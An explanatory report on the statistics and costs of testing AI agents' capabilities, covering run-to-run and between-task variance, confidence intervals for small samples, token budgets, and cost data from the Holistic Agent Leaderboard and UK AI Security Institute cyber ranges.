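# Cost, run-to-run variance and small samples in tests of what AI agents can do

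## What an agent test measures and where its uncertainty comes from

In an agent test, a developer or an outside evaluator gives an AI agent a task, lets it work on its own, and checks whether it finished. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The task may be to repair a program, run a machine-learning experiment or attack a simulated computer network. Companies and governments use the results to judge whether a new model has abilities that could do serious harm. They often have to judge from a handful of attempts, because long attempts are expensive, hard tasks are scarce and the time before a release is short. An agent can also succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, even though nothing has changed. A score is therefore an estimate, and its error comes partly from chance within each attempt and partly from the choice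 of tasks.

### One long task

The UK government's AI Security Institute uses Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to test whether an AI system can break into such a network. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it is the hardest one the institute has used, with stronger security controls than an earlier one, The Last Ones, and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

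Breaking into this network is one task, a self-contained assignment with a rule for scoring success. An agent's complete attempt at it is a run, also called a trial, rollout, trajectory or epoch. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest in about five hours. GPT-6 Astra has only 11 results because an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). So the sample behind the headline is one task and about a dozen runs of each model.

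A language model only produces text, so to attack a network it needs a scaffold, the software that passes its commands to a computer, returns the results and repeats the cycle. The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that keeps the attack away from real machines. The tester also sets a token budget, which limits how much text the agent may process in a run, counted in word fragments called tokens. Changing the scaffold, sandbox or token budget can change the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" is a test of the scaffold and the model working together. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly works and a somewhat smaller number of engineering records, and concluded that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system.

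Before the runs that count, testers usually try different scaffolds, prompts and settings to find the ones that bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. Without it, they may record a failure where a better prompt would have led to a success. But if they tune the settings on the same tasks that produce the final score, the score will overstate the agent's ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends separate sets of test items for tuning and for scoring. This guide, by the AI bodies of nine countries and the European Union, is mostly about simpler tests than agent tests.

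Results like those from Zero Energy feed into formal judgements of how dangerous a model is. OpenAI places a model at the "Critical" level of cyber ability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Nobody can responsibly test these abilities on working power grids, so testers have to use simulated networks. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that the model's preliminary test results were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Ruling it out would require showing that the model lacks these abilities, and a few failed runs are weak evidence of that.

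### Once, at least once, every time

The simplest score is pass@1, the chance that a single run succeeds. Two related scores describe what happens over several runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. For a single task on which every run has the same chance p of success, independently of the others:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

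Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate per run. Over three runs, it has a 42% chance of succeeding every time and a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The right score depends on the use. A company that wants an agent to handle refunds needs it to work every time, while an attacker who can retry unnoticed needs only one success. For judging danger, pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k runs) is therefore often more relevant than pass@1 (the chance of success in a single run), which understates the risk.

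Over a whole set of tasks, both scores also depend on how successes are distributed across the tasks. In *CORE-Bench* (2024), a test of whether agents can reproduce the computations in published research, an agent using the model GPT-4o had a pass@1 of 22.2% and a pass^3 of 8.9% on the hardest version. If the agent had had the same 22.2% chance on every task, it would have succeeded three times in a row on only about 1% of them. Instead, it succeeded reliably on some tasks and rarely or never on others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none.

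### Two kinds of variance

Run-to-run variance is the spread in results when the same agent repeats the same task under the same settings. Models choose each word partly at random, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists hardware, the test environment and the scoring procedure as causes. Setting the model's "temperature", which controls its randomness, to zero does not remove the variance, because the provider's servers process requests in batches, which can alter the output. Small early differences can grow over a long task because each action changes what the agent sees next.

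The Last Ones, the easier of the two British networks, takes 32 steps to complete. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If that is the model's true success rate, a test with only one attempt would have had a 40% chance of recording a failure.

Between-task variance is the spread in an agent's true success rates from one task to another. More runs give a better estimate of this spread but cannot reduce it, because it is a property of the tasks and the agent. Two sets of tasks can have the same average score but very different mixtures of between-task and run-to-run variance. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, February 2026) compares two groups of questions on which a set of language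 models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question but differed more from question to question. The pattern was reversed when the models judged whether logical arguments were valid.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this split into the testing of language models. Suppose there are N tasks and the agent makes m runs at each. On task i its true chance of success is pᵢ. A single run scores 1 or 0, and the variance of that score is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is zero when the agent always or never succeeds and largest, at 0.25, when it succeeds half the time. Averaging m runs divides this by m. Averaging over N tasks divides it again by N. If the N tasks are the only ones anyone cares about, the variance of the mean score is:

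E(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / (Nm)

where E means the average over tasks. If the tasks stand for a wider population of similar ones, the tester could equally have ended up with an easier or a harder set, and this adds a term:

(1/N) [Var(pᵢ) + E(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/m]

Only the second part is divided by m. The square root of either expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one.

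NIST uses the shorter formula for what it calls "benchmark accuracy" and the longer one for "generalized accuracy", and notes that two models may differ significantly in one but not the other. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, is stricter about when to use the shorter formula. Wang accepts it when the specific questions matter in themselves, as with an important unsolved problem, but argues that most tests are meant to measure an underlying ability, so the choice of questions must count as a source of error.

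It is hard to disagree with him about tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Critical level refers to many hardened systems, and Zero Energy is one of them. The 12 successes are good evidence of GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of success on that network. They don't show how much that chance would vary across other hardened networks, because Var(pᵢ) cannot be estimated from a single task. Miller's derivation also assumes that the tester drew the tasks at random from a large unseen population. In practice, experts build the tasks they know how to build, and a standard error does not account for how those tasks differ from real targets.

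### Thirty tasks

Suppose an agent faces 30 tasks. It always solves ten, never solves another ten, and solves the remaining ten half the time. Its true average is 50%, the between-task variance is 1/6, and the average run-to-run variance is 1/12.

| Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error if the tasks stand for a wider population | Standard error if only these tasks matter |
|---|---|---|---|
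| 1 | 30 | 9.1 points | 5.3 points |
| 2 | 60 | 8.3 points | 3.7 points |
| 6 | 180 | 7.8 points | 2.2 points |
| No limit | No limit | 7.5 points | 0 |

If only these 30 tasks matter, running each one six times instead of once cuts the error by more than half. If they stand for a wider population of tasks, those extra runs only reduce the error from 9.1 points to 7.8, and further repeats can't bring it below 7.5. Running 45 different tasks once each would also give an error of 7.5 points. Running 180 different tasks once each would give 3.7, at the same cost as running the 30 tasks six times if all tasks cost the same to run.

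Running the same tasks more times cannot replace adding new tasks. This is a problem for anyone testing dangerous capabilities, because more runs need only money and machine time, while building a realistic network for a new task takes months of expert work.

How much repeat runs help depends on how much of the variance is run-to-run and how much is between tasks. Miller works through a case in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which makes run-to-run variance twice the between-task variance. Compared with one run per task, two runs remove a third of the total variance, four remove half, and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds. In the 30-task example above, the ratio is reversed, and repetition can remove at most one third.

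Repeated runs also reveal the mixture. With one run per task, the tester sees about 15 successes and 15 failures and can't tell which tasks the agent solves reliably and which it solves half the time. An agent that solved every one of the 30 tasks half the time would produce much the same record. But given six tries at each task, that agent would solve 98% of the tasks at least once, while the agent with the mixture would solve 66%.

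Elicitation also uses some of the tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80% of test items for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score, though it notes that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. Applied literally to 30 tasks, that split leaves six to nine for the published result. With one run each, the standard error for the wider population of tasks would be between 17 and 20 percentage points.

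### Confidence intervals and power

A confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range around the score. A 95% interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The usual formula, which Miller recommends for large tests, is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the 30 tasks run once each, the interval for the wider population is roughly 32% to 68%. Running each task six times narrows it to 35% to 65%.

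Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real difference of a given size. It matters when testers compare a new model's capabilities with the last one's. An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer version completed it in 6 of 10. The newer version may well be better, but ten runs each are too few to show it. If the nine successes fell at random among the twenty runs, they would split at least that unevenly about 37% of the time. A tester would need around 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

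For comparisons over many tasks, Miller gives a formula for the number needed. With the conventional 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, and m runs per task for both agents, it is:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/m + σ²_B/m) / δ²

Here δ is the gap to detect, ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the two agents' true success rates, and σ²_A and σ²_B are their average run-to-run variances. Because δ is squared, halving the gap quadruples the number of tasks needed. In Miller's example, with ω² at 1/9 and no run-to-run variance, detecting a gap of 3 percentage points takes about 969 tasks. The formula also gives the smallest gap that a test of a given size can reliably detect. With 30 tasks, the same ω² and a run-to-run variance of 1/6 for each agent, that gap is 34 percentage points with one run per task and 19 with ten.

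The formula assumes a paired comparison, in which both agents attempt the same tasks and the tester subtracts their scores task by task. The same tasks tend to be hard for both agents, so subtracting cancels much of the between-task variance. The remaining variance is often mostly run-to-run variance, which repeats do reduce. Wang measured this across many tests and more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. On a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two models had to be about 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem, but only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over repeated answers.

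This qualifies the lesson from the 30 tasks, because repeats help much more when comparing two similar agents. They help less in judging whether an agent has crossed a danger threshold, which depends on its level of ability rather than its lead over another agent. Wang's two main programming tests also had 164 and 500 problems, which gives far more to average over than a test with ten long tasks.

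### Related tasks count for less

All these formulas treat the tasks as independent. But tasks often come in families, such as several attacks on the same network or several bugs from the same software project, and an agent that succeeds at one task in a family will probably succeed at the others. The test then provides fewer independent pieces of evidence than it has tasks. Miller found that accounting for this roughly tripled the standard error of one reading-comprehension test, which asks many questions about each passage.

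Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, the factor by which the variance grows. With V tasks from each source it is approximately:

1 + (V − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how alike tasks from the same source are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for interchangeable. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked how well this idea predicts the spread of real test results. For school mathematics problems made by changing the details in a template, ρ was 0.74, and taking 100 problems from 10 templates instead of 100 raised the standard deviation of the score from 2.7 points to 9.2. Programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike, with ρ at about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects were worth only about 26 drawn at random. Qiu also found that the textbook formula needs corrections when the pool of tasks is small, as it usually is, and that leaving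 them out produced errors of 13 to 35%.

Repeated runs are an extreme case of this clustering, since all the runs in a cluster share the same task. In the 30-task example, the correlation ρ between two runs of the same task is 2/3. With six runs per task, the design effect is 4.3, so the 180 runs give as much information about the wider population of tasks as single runs of about 42 different tasks. A tester who treated the 180 runs as independent would report a standard error of 3.7 points instead of the correct 7.8.

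### When the normal approximation fails

The recipe of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. With few results, the approximation becomes inaccurate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the most obvious failure occurs when an agent succeeds every time or fails every time, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval has zero width. Applied to GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs, the recipe would give a success rate of exactly 100%, with no uncertainty.

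The problem also affects less extreme scores, though less severely. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 sets of test results with known true success rates, each with 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrapping, a popular alternative that resamples the observed results, also produced intervals that missed the true rate too often.

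Better methods exist and need almost no computation. For a single success rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula that works well in small samples, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every success rate as equally likely. The Wilson interval runs from 31% to 83% for the 6 successes in 10 attempts at The Last Ones, and from 11% to 60% for the earlier version's 3 in 10. Neither method accounts for tasks being grouped into families. In the simulations with grouped tasks, only a Bayesian model that explicitly included the families had the right coverage at every sample size.

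NIST recommends a related approach, the generalized linear mixed model, a regression that jointly estimates each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty. Results from many systems therefore help estimate how hard each question is. On 22 AI models and three question sets, this approach gave narrower intervals than simple averaging. The added precision depends on assumptions, such as how difficulties are distributed. Question sets like those NIST used provide enough data to check these assumptions, but ten long agent tasks provide little, so a narrow interval from such a small test may reflect the assumptions more than the evidence.

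### What zero successes can rule out

The case that matters most for a danger judgement is also the one in which the usual recipe gives nothing usable. An agent fails every run, and someone has to decide whether it lacks the ability. The exact calculation is short. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

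p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 45% after 5 failed runs, 26% after 10 and 10% after 30. To bring it below 1%, a tester would need 299 failures and no successes. The same calculation can be applied to successes instead of failures. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs on Zero Energy, which puts its success rate there at 78% or more.

Ten failures in a row are less reassuring than they look, because the upper bound on the success rate is still 26%. At that rate, ten straight failures would happen one time in twenty, and an attacker making ten more attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A Bayesian analysis that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely lowers the bound only slightly, to 24%.

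The upper bound on an agent's success rate also depends on how the failed runs are spread across tasks. Thirty failed runs at one task limit the success rate on that task to 10%. One failed run at each of 30 randomly chosen tasks limits the average success rate across the population of tasks to 10%. Ten failed runs at each of three randomly chosen tasks do not support a 10% bound on that average. If the agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the repeats add no information, and the tester has only three independent failures, which leave an upper bound of 63%.

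## What agent tests cost: the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and later price studies

Showing that an agent almost never succeeds at a task requires paying for hundreds of failed runs. One run can cost less than a cent or several hundred dollars, depending on the task, the model and the scaffold. Long runs are especially expensive because their cost grows faster than their length.

### Why a long run costs so much

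Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, with a higher price for text the model writes (output) than for text it reads (input). The model does not store an agent's earlier steps, so at every step the scaffold resends the whole history, including the instructions and all earlier commands and results. Oz points out in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that this makes the bill grow with the square of the session's length.

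Suppose each step adds a tokens to the history. The model reads a tokens at the first step, 2a at the second and na at step n. Over the whole run it reads:

a × (1 + 2 + … + n) = a × n(n + 1)/2

If an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the history ends up 200,000 tokens long, but the model processes 20.1 million input tokens in total.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a current price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for one of the strongest models on sale. Reading 20.1 million tokens at that price costs about $161. If the model wrote half of the new text, the output adds $4, so nearly all of the bill is for rereading.

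Providers reduce this cost by caching, or storing the processed history so that the model does not reprocess it at every step. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to read from the cache, a fortieth of the normal input price. If each token costs the full input price once and the cached price after that, the reading costs less than $6 and the whole run less than $10.

| Steps | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
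|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 million | $42 | $4 |
| 200 | 20 million | $165 | $10 |
| 400 | 80 million | $650 | $27 |

Caching makes long runs much cheaper, but doubling their length still more than doubles the cost. The discount depends on the earlier history staying unchanged, so a scaffold that edits its history loses part of the discount. When the history reaches the limit of what the model can read at once, the scaffold has to shorten or summarise it. From then on the cost per step stops rising, but the agent may lose information it needs.

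### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The best public accounts of what agent tests cost come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks). The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. None of the benchmarks covered cybersecurity, and most tasks were much shorter than an attack on a company network.

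Costs vary widely around the average. The table shows the cheapest and most expensive pass (one run at every task) on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Cheapest pass | Most expensive pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | Analyses scientific data | 102 | $0.19 | $77 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | 50 | $2.00 | $180 |
| USACO | Solves programming-contest problems | 307 | $1.46 | $276 |
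| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces published computations | 45 | $2.05 | $510 |
| SciCode | Writes scientific programs | 65 | $0.12 | $625 |
| AssistantBench | Does time-consuming web research | 33 | $2.18 | $780 |
| Online Mind2Web | Operates live websites | 300 | $5.03 | $1,610 |
| GAIA | Answers questions using web search and other tools | 165 | $7.80 | $1,686 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairs real software | 50 | $4.16 | $1,790 |

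These prices range from about a fifth of a cent to $36 per task. Much of the difference comes from the models. In September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. The top figure for software repair is too high because Kapoor and colleagues had not yet accounted for caching savings in the scaffold that produced it.

The team did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it expected the test to cost about $20,000, half the cost of the entire study. For most combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, the team could afford only one run per task. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, four combinations tied for first place by solving 27 of the 50 tasks, at listed costs from $259 to $1,790. The 95% Wilson interval for 27 out of 50 is 40% to 67%, so the tie is weak evidence that the four are equally good.

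The team also wasted about $1,000 testing a scaffold for TAU-bench. They had to throw out the results after discovering that the scaffold contained examples from the test itself.

### Higher bills without higher scores

The most expensive GAIA run on the live leaderboard, which is more recent than the paper, used OpenAI's o3 with the project's general-purpose scaffold. According to HAL's results page *o3 Medium (April 2025)*, that run cost $2,829, and the model answered 28.5% of the questions correctly. With a scaffold built for web research, the same model cost $136 and answered 32.7%. The general-purpose scaffold cost about 21 times as much on the same questions, with no sign of a better result.

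Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that Exgentic, a $22,000 comparison of agent configurations, found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks. A spread that large is plausible, since changing the scaffold alone accounted for a factor of 21 in the o3 results.

Changing the model can also make a big difference. On AssistantBench, with the same scaffold, Claude Opus 4.1 at its high reasoning setting cost $780 and scored 13.8%, while o3 cost $15 and scored 38.8%. The 13.8% score probably understates what Opus 4.1 could do. The benchmark's instructions were not to guess, and Kapoor and colleagues found that Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even when it had found the right information.

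The Holistic Agent Leaderboard also compared lower and higher reasoning settings, which control how much a model thinks before it acts. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave no improvement. But chance alone would produce about that result if the setting had no effect, since at least half of the comparisons would come out level or worse. Because the data come mostly from single runs on small benchmarks, they cannot show whether extra reasoning helps a little, hurts a little or does nothing.

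Someone testing for dangerous capabilities can spend a lot without bringing out the model's full ability, because an unsuitable scaffold can waste most of the tokens. But a cheap set-up may miss abilities that appear only when the agent has more tokens to work with. Elicitation therefore requires runs of its own, which add to the cost of testing.

Some benchmarks are still expensive to run. *EarlyEval* (2026), a study of how to predict an agent's result before a run ends, collected the costs of three leading models from a public leaderboard that runs them all on the same scaffold. A pass through SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task set from which the 50-task version comes, cost several hundred dollars. A pass through SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $1,000 for two of the three models and more than $2,200 for the most expensive one.

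### When grading also costs money

Software repair is cheap to grade because a computer can run the repaired program and check it. Research is harder to grade. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. They estimated that a 12-hour run with OpenAI's o1 cost $400 per paper on average, or $8,000 for all 20.

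Human experts needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt, so the team used another language model, o3-mini, as the judge. It reads about 50 million tokens to check each attempt against a long list of requirements. This costs $66 per paper and brings the total for one pass to about $9,300, excluding machine rental. Using o1 as the judge would have cost $830 per paper, twice as much as the run itself, and o1 was barely more accurate than o3-mini when compared with human grades.

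A PaperBench run costs $466 including grading, about 250 times the average cost of a run in HAL. Starace and colleagues still ran each model three times on every paper. In their main comparison, o1 scored 13.2%, with a standard error of 0.3 points. That error almost certainly covers only the variation between repeats. If it also covered the choice of papers, o1's scores on the 20 papers would have to differ from one another by only a point or two.

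They also released a cheaper version, which checks the agent's code without running it. They expected it to halve the cost of the runs, and grading costs $10 per paper. But o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so scores on the cheaper version predict scores on the full one poorly.

Writing the grading requirements for the test also took several weeks per paper and needed the help of one of the paper's original authors.

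### What repeats do to the bill

Hugging Face calculates that doing every run eight times would raise the cost of the HAL study from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of testing one agent on PaperBench to more than $75,000.

Repeated runs add only modest precision if the tasks represent a wider population, as in the earlier example with 30 tasks. On a 50-task benchmark where an agent's success rates on individual tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, paying for eight runs per task instead of one reduces the standard error only from 7.1 to 4.6 percentage points.

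Repeated runs are more useful for measuring how reliably an agent performs a particular task. Hugging Face cites an agent that scored 60% on the customer-service test TAU-bench in a single run, but 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row.

The price per run also limits what a tester can rule out when an agent fails every run. The next table shows how many runs of a single task $10,000 would buy, and the 95% upper bound on the agent's success rate if all of them failed.

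| Type of run | Price per run | Runs for $10,000 | Upper bound if all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average HAL run | $1.84 | 5,434 | 0.06% |
| 200 steps with caching | $9.58 | 1,043 | 0.3% |
| 200 steps without caching | $165 | 60 | 4.9% |
| PaperBench run with grading | $466 | 21 | 13% |

At PaperBench prices, getting the bound below 1% would take about $139,000 for a single task.

### Why agent benchmarks are hard to shorten

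Testers can also save money by using fewer tasks, which works very well for tests made of short questions. According to Hugging Face, researchers cut the computing needed for HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another group replaced a 14,000-question exam with 100 carefully chosen questions and estimated the full score to within about 2%, because many of the original questions were redundant.

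Agent benchmarks usually contain only dozens or hundreds of tasks. A hundredfold cut that reduces 14,000 questions to 140 would leave less than one of CORE-Bench Hard's 45 tasks. Also, a task that separated good agents from bad ones last year may not do so for agents with a different scaffold.

In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) used past results from eight agent benchmarks to test how far such benchmarks can shrink. The method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. Tasks that nearly all agents pass, or nearly all fail, do little to distinguish better agents from worse ones. For a task with pass rate p, the information about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half.

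This removed 44 to 70% of the tasks on seven of the benchmarks. The typical cost of testing one agent on all six that have cost data would fall from about $720 to $280, if the remaining tasks cost as much as the removed ones. The eighth benchmark, SciCode, was so hard that only four of its 65 tasks fell within the range, too few to use.

The shortened benchmarks ranked agents well. The correlation between the short and full rankings averaged 0.94, where 1 means an identical order, and never fell below 0.87. Predicting an agent's actual score was much harder. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the short versions explained 90% of the variation in full scores when the new agent resembled those already tested, but only 65% when it used an unfamiliar scaffold.

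This method is a good way to save money on a public leaderboard, where readers mainly want to know which agent is better. It is much less suitable for judging how dangerous an agent is, and Ndzomga advises against it when testers need to make claims about absolute ability. The method also drops the hardest tasks, because almost every earlier agent failed them, but a safety tester may need to know when a new model first succeeds at one of those tasks.

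If a new model suddenly solves most of the tasks that used to be of medium difficulty, testers need to run the full benchmark again and choose a new subset. They can save money without permanently discarding any tasks by stopping a series of runs once the result is clear, but they need rules to prevent misleading results.

### Who can afford to test

Hugging Face argues that academics, government safety institutes and journalists who test the strongest agents now run out of money before they reach technical limits. It estimates that comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000. If only the developers can afford reliable tests, outsiders can do little to check what those companies report.

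HAL supports part of this argument. A Princeton University team managed a large study, but it relied on grants from several organisations and on free credits from OpenAI, whose models were among those tested. It still left out the most expensive combination and mostly made single runs. In this case, a lack of money made the results less precise and the testers partly dependent on a company they were evaluating, but it did not prevent independent testing. The leaderboard now lists 26,597 runs, and the team has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability.

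An outside tester with enough money may still need a developer's cooperation. Kapoor and colleagues found that Anthropic's default spending limit was $5,000 a month even for customers in its highest tier, so larger tests needed special permission. Limits on how fast customers could send requests also slowed their work. Starace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, could not finish testing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on PaperBench because of such request limits.

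The argument is weaker for government institutes. Hugging Face itself mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute ran agents for millions of steps to study the effect of larger token budgets. At least one institute, though perhaps not all, can therefore pay for tests that cost far more than most university groups can afford.

Price is much less of an obstacle for developers. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a leading model at $50 million to $100 million, so even a $320,000 evaluation is less than 1% of that cost. Developers also run their own models at cost rather than at list price. When a developer bases a safety judgement on ten runs, a lack of suitable tasks, machines or time before the release is therefore a more plausible explanation than a lack of money.

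Some of the cost to outsiders is avoidable. Hugging Face points out that different groups often pay for nearly the same test because earlier testers published only a final score. If testers published the result and full record of every run, others could reuse them and spend their money on new tests. Ndzomga's study was possible only because two leaderboards, HAL and Terminal-Bench, had published results for each task. Sharing helps less with a new model, because no earlier results exist for it.

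### Falling prices and longer tasks

Testing may soon become cheap. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Epoch AI researcher Cottier (2025) reported that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 each year. If PaperBench followed the slow end of that range, matching o1's result would cost about $1,000 after one year instead of $9,300.

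But Cottier used these figures to argue for spending more on tests now. Thorough testing of the newest abilities might cost millions of dollars a year, but those abilities will soon be cheap enough for many people to use. A tester who waits for the price to fall will learn about a dangerous ability at about the time it becomes widely available. Falling prices make old tests cheaper to repeat but do little to reduce the cost of testing a new model for the first time.

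Researchers also disagree about whether agents are becoming more expensive for each hour of human work they can do. One approach takes the budget per task at which an agent's results stop improving and divides it by the length of task the agent can usually complete. By this measure, the hourly cost seems to be rising quickly. Critics object that this overstates the hourly cost, because the budget has to be large enough for the longest tasks the agent ever solves but is divided by the length of a much shorter one.

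The critics instead compare the cost of successful runs with what a person would charge for the same work. They find that agents cost a small fraction of what people do, and that this fraction has not been rising. Their method may understate what agents cost, because agents tend to succeed on tasks that need fewer tokens. The available data also come from agents with different scaffolds, which makes any trend in cost hard to measure.

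Even the critics' view implies that testing will become more expensive. Suppose an agent always costs 3% as much as a person who earns $100 an hour. A one-hour task then costs $3 per run, and a 30-hour task costs $90. As agents become able to do longer tasks, testers need longer tasks to find their limits, so each run costs more even if the hourly price stays the same. Testers also pay for failed runs, which can use up the entire token budget.

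## How much computing to allow each run: the UK AI Security Institute's token-budget experiments

A small token budget keeps a test cheap but makes failures harder to interpret, because the agent may lack the ability or may have run out of tokens before finishing. In experiments published in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much agents' scores rise with larger token budgets.

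### What a token limit does to a score

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports how OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did on the institute's six hacking tasks that would each take a human expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the model succeeded every time on five of them but not on the sixth. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too.

A token limit can turn a success into a failure but not the other way round, so it biases the score downwards. Repeating the test under the same limit does not remove the bias.

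To see the size of the effect, a tester can let every run go on for a long time and record how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, draw their curves this way. If κᵢ is the number of tokens at which run i first succeeds, the score at budget t is:

S(t) = (number of runs with κᵢ ≤ t) / (total number of runs)

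Suppose an agent makes four runs. Three succeed, after 3, 12 and 40 million tokens, and the fourth fails. The agent's score is 25% with a budget of 10 million tokens, 50% with 20 million and 75% with 50 million. One set of long runs therefore gives the score at every smaller budget, provided the agent would have worked the same way under a tighter limit. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is only a lower bound on what the agent can do.

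A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones a safety tester cares about most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time the task takes a skilled person, across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. A task that takes a person one minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. The pattern has large exceptions, though. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest hacking tasks on every attempt, within 2.5 million tokens.

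Agents that use more tokens on longer tasks are not necessarily less economical. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more because a task is larger from spending more relative to what a person would charge for the same task.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The effect of a limit is clearest on the institute's two older simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens per run, and no model completed all 32 steps with a budget below 30 million. With a limit of 10 million, every model would have had a completion rate of zero, including the version of Claude Mythos Preview that finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

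GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved the second network, Cooling Tower, until the newer version of Mythos Preview did so, also in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI expects models would do still better with more than 100 million tokens.

The institute also plots the average number of steps each model completes as it uses more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues, who work at the institute, examined these curves for five models, with five runs each. Three curves were still rising at 100 million tokens. Those for the oldest model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 was stuck at an early stage, while Mythos Preview was completing most of the attack. A flat curve therefore shows that extra tokens have stopped helping, but not whether the model is weak or strong.

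AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* plots each model's average over ten runs, with shading from the worst run to the best. This shading is easy to mistake for a confidence interval for the average, but it tends to widen as the tester adds runs, whereas a confidence interval would narrow. If the runs are independent and no two have the same result, an eleventh run has a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside the range of the first ten.

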